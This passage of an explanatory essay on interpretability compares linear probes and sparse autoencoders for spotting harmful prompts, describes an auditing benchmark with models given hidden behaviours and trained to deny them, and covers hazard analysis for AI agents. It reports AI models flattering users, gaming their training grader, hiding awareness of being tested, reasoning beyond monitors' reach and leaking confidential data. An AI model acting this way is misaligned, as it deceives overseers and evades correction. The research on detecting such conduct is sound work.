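The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests. To some of the harmful prompts, the researchers added jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also put harmful requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text, so that a probe couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary. They then tested the probes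 on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks not used in training.

| Method | Prompts like those in training | Prompts from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Probe on one autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse, though sometimes close |
| Probe on about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse |
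| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.002 below the first row | 0.04 to 0.05 below the first row |

The probe with unrestricted inputs did best on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder to do better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

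The last row of the table suggests that the autoencoder discards some of the information a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts. If the scores in that row are AUCs, the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly with the autoencoder, instead of one in 1,000. Another possible reason is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. Other tests gave mixed results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception, and an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage.

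As with the sepsis alerts, most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its AUC is very high. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, only one flag in 11 will be right. But a probe that uses little compute can pass its flags to a slower check instead of to a busy doctor.

### The question marks in the data

The autoencoder did help in one way before the final comparison, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in form. Among the features that best separated the two, one of the strongest seemed to represent question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions.

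A probe trained on those data could learn to classify questions as safe. The imaginary probe with two activations makes this mistake. It gives a harmful question with activations (3, 2) a total of −2, and so a 12% probability of being harmful. Held-out prompts from the same two collections would not expose the error, just as held-out pneumonia records couldn't expose the error about asthma.

Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes they compared. The linear probe's excellent score therefore depended partly on the method it outperformed. They say that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks without reading the data themselves. But they also cite researchers who found similar flaws by looking at the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly.

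The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because several other projects had also produced disappointing results. They kept autoencoders as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said linear probes worked well enough and took little enough compute to help monitor leading models. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, including prompting and probing, and to try complex ones only when those fail.

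Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, countered that even if an autoencoder were perfect, a probe restricted to a few of its features might not work better on new data. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and the result reveals little about autoencoders in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if they do it worse than a simple probe.

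Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the researchers began with a human concept of harm and looked for it in the model, which might use a slightly different one. A probe trained on human labels would be better at finding what people mean by harm, but the model's own concept might better predict what the model will do.

*Position* (2025), a paper that defends sparse autoencoders, accepts that they may be worse at acting on concepts researchers already know. It argues that they are more valuable for discovering unknown concepts, such as false correlations in a model that predicts health outcomes. The question marks and the asthma rule are both examples of this.

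### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

Researchers can't train a probe if they don't know what to train it on. In 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers studied this problem with an "auditing game", in which teams searched a model for an objective that nobody had told them about. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed among the best tools for this. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had also proved a good way to investigate the model's training data. He concluded that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than his team had realised. Outside auditors often can't use this method, because developers seldom share all their training data.

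In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models and tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour.

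A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the investigator. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
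| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use in its replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without a second model to write varied prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from a standard set of 106 test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they would work on a black box. Tools that use the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

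Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced the right evidence, but the investigator, a small model from 2025, didn't use it well. The model used the tools too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger model might get more from the same tools. Clinicians in the Michigan trial had similar trouble with heatmaps.

The standard test scenarios come closest to a list of dangers written in advance. They mostly concern serious sabotage, and their designers didn't intend them to cover every worrying behaviour. With the scenarios, the investigator identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. The scenarios helped the investigator find a behaviour that tends to emerge over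 several turns, but may have distracted it from one that showed up in ordinary conversation.

The researchers planted these behaviours and hid them from the investigator. Several, such as flattery and invented citations, are well-known faults of language models, so an investigator with ten guesses might try them anyway. The benchmark can't show how well any tool finds a danger that no one has thought of.

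### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has since developed a more open-ended method that produces sentences instead of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the language model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activations match the originals.

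The results of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so an investigator must first decide what a feature means. Natural language autoencoders address this weakness by producing sentences that the investigator can read directly.

Agents using the new method beat the baselines in a test that had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which makes the method more useful to outside auditors than semantic search. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, they found that the model tailored its answers to the automatic grader that scores them during training.

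Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to badly formed training data. They also suggested that the model often treated a situation as a test without writing this down. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Apparent false alarms occurred in 4% of ordinary use, so results just above 5% are weak evidence. The signs also increased or decreased as expected when the researchers made the tests more or less realistic, which is stronger evidence.

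The method uses one black box to explain another, a weakness Rudin would recognise. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, but doesn't directly reward them for being true or clear to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. An auditor would also need to check a particular sentence with other methods before relying on it.

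Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most of a network's individual neurons directly, which would make both kinds of autoencoder less necessary. Cammarata thinks flaws in older networks and weak tools are much of the reason researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. After ordinary improvements to one image network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and being able to interpret a neuron doesn't by itself show that it matters for safety.

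### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. The team now focuses on problems that affect safety work immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens.

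Both require looking inside the model, which seems to conflict with the success of black-box tools in *AuditBench*. But Lindsey is concerned about newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Black-box tools may find less as models do more of their reasoning in their activations. The models in *AuditBench* are based on one from 2024, so their results aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

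Someone who builds a monitor has to decide in advance what it should detect, but an investigator can start from an incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carried out against a real system, and ask what led to it. The danger may be added to the list because of the incident, as with the Tempe crash.

### Where the list of dangers comes from

The DeepMind team chose harmful intent because they could measure it objectively, other people cared about it, and autoencoders seemed likely to do well on it. Those are good reasons to choose a research task, but they don't come from an analysis of what could go wrong.

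*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found a similar gap in the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic method for finding hazards. On that evidence, a reader in 2025 could not have traced these companies' probes back to a hazard analysis.

To show what such an analysis might look like, Mylius applied STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions, to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main hazard was the agent sending confidential data outside the company. Mylius's diagram of who controls what included the developers, the monitoring models and the people who review suspicious work.

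One control action is shutting the agent down, which is unsafe if it comes too late. Mylius suggests that staff might delay because they want to finish important research, or because the security team lacks the authority to overrule its managers. No probe could detect either cause, because neither would appear in the agent's activations. In another scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nobody notices because nothing checks that the memory is empty.

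Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The evidence is limited. Mylius compared the results with another group's sketch of a safety case, which was not meant to be complete, and doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time on STPA and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also favours the method but says that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

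Mylius proposes using the results to design evaluations and monitoring, but the worked example doesn't include a probe design. The following illustration includes one, for a chatbot that answers medical questions and blocks its reply whenever a probe detects harmful intent in the user's prompt.

| How blocking could be unsafe | Example | What the team would add |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | A patient asks how much insulin to take, and the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose | A separate check on the answer |
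| It happens when it shouldn't | A nurse asks what dose of insulin is dangerous, to set a safety limit on a pump | Test prompts written by clinicians |
| It happens too late | The patient reads the answer before the check is finished | A check that finishes before the answer appears |

The first row is the most important, because even a perfect probe for harmful intent would miss it. The patient means no harm, so the probe should not flag them. An AUC of 0.999 doesn't measure how well the probe detects this danger, because the outcome the probe learned to predict doesn't include the danger.

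Naming a danger also doesn't provide the examples needed to train a probe. Marks describes a model that might output either the answer it calculates to be correct or the answer it predicts people will think is correct. When people know the right answer, the two are often the same, so ordinary examples can't train a probe to distinguish them.

Marks thinks most of the value of looking inside models comes from cases like this, where researchers know the danger but lack data that isolate it. He attributes only about 35% of the value to discovering problems that nobody expected. In earlier work, he and others studied a classifier that had wrongly learned to rely on gender. They found the autoencoder features related to gender and switched them off, without needing labelled examples of gender. Caruana's doctors could edit the asthma term in much the same way, but their model already had a named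 variable for it.

Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so Marks admits that the task was easier than it had seemed. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since a team willing to put that much work into interpretability could create the missing examples instead.
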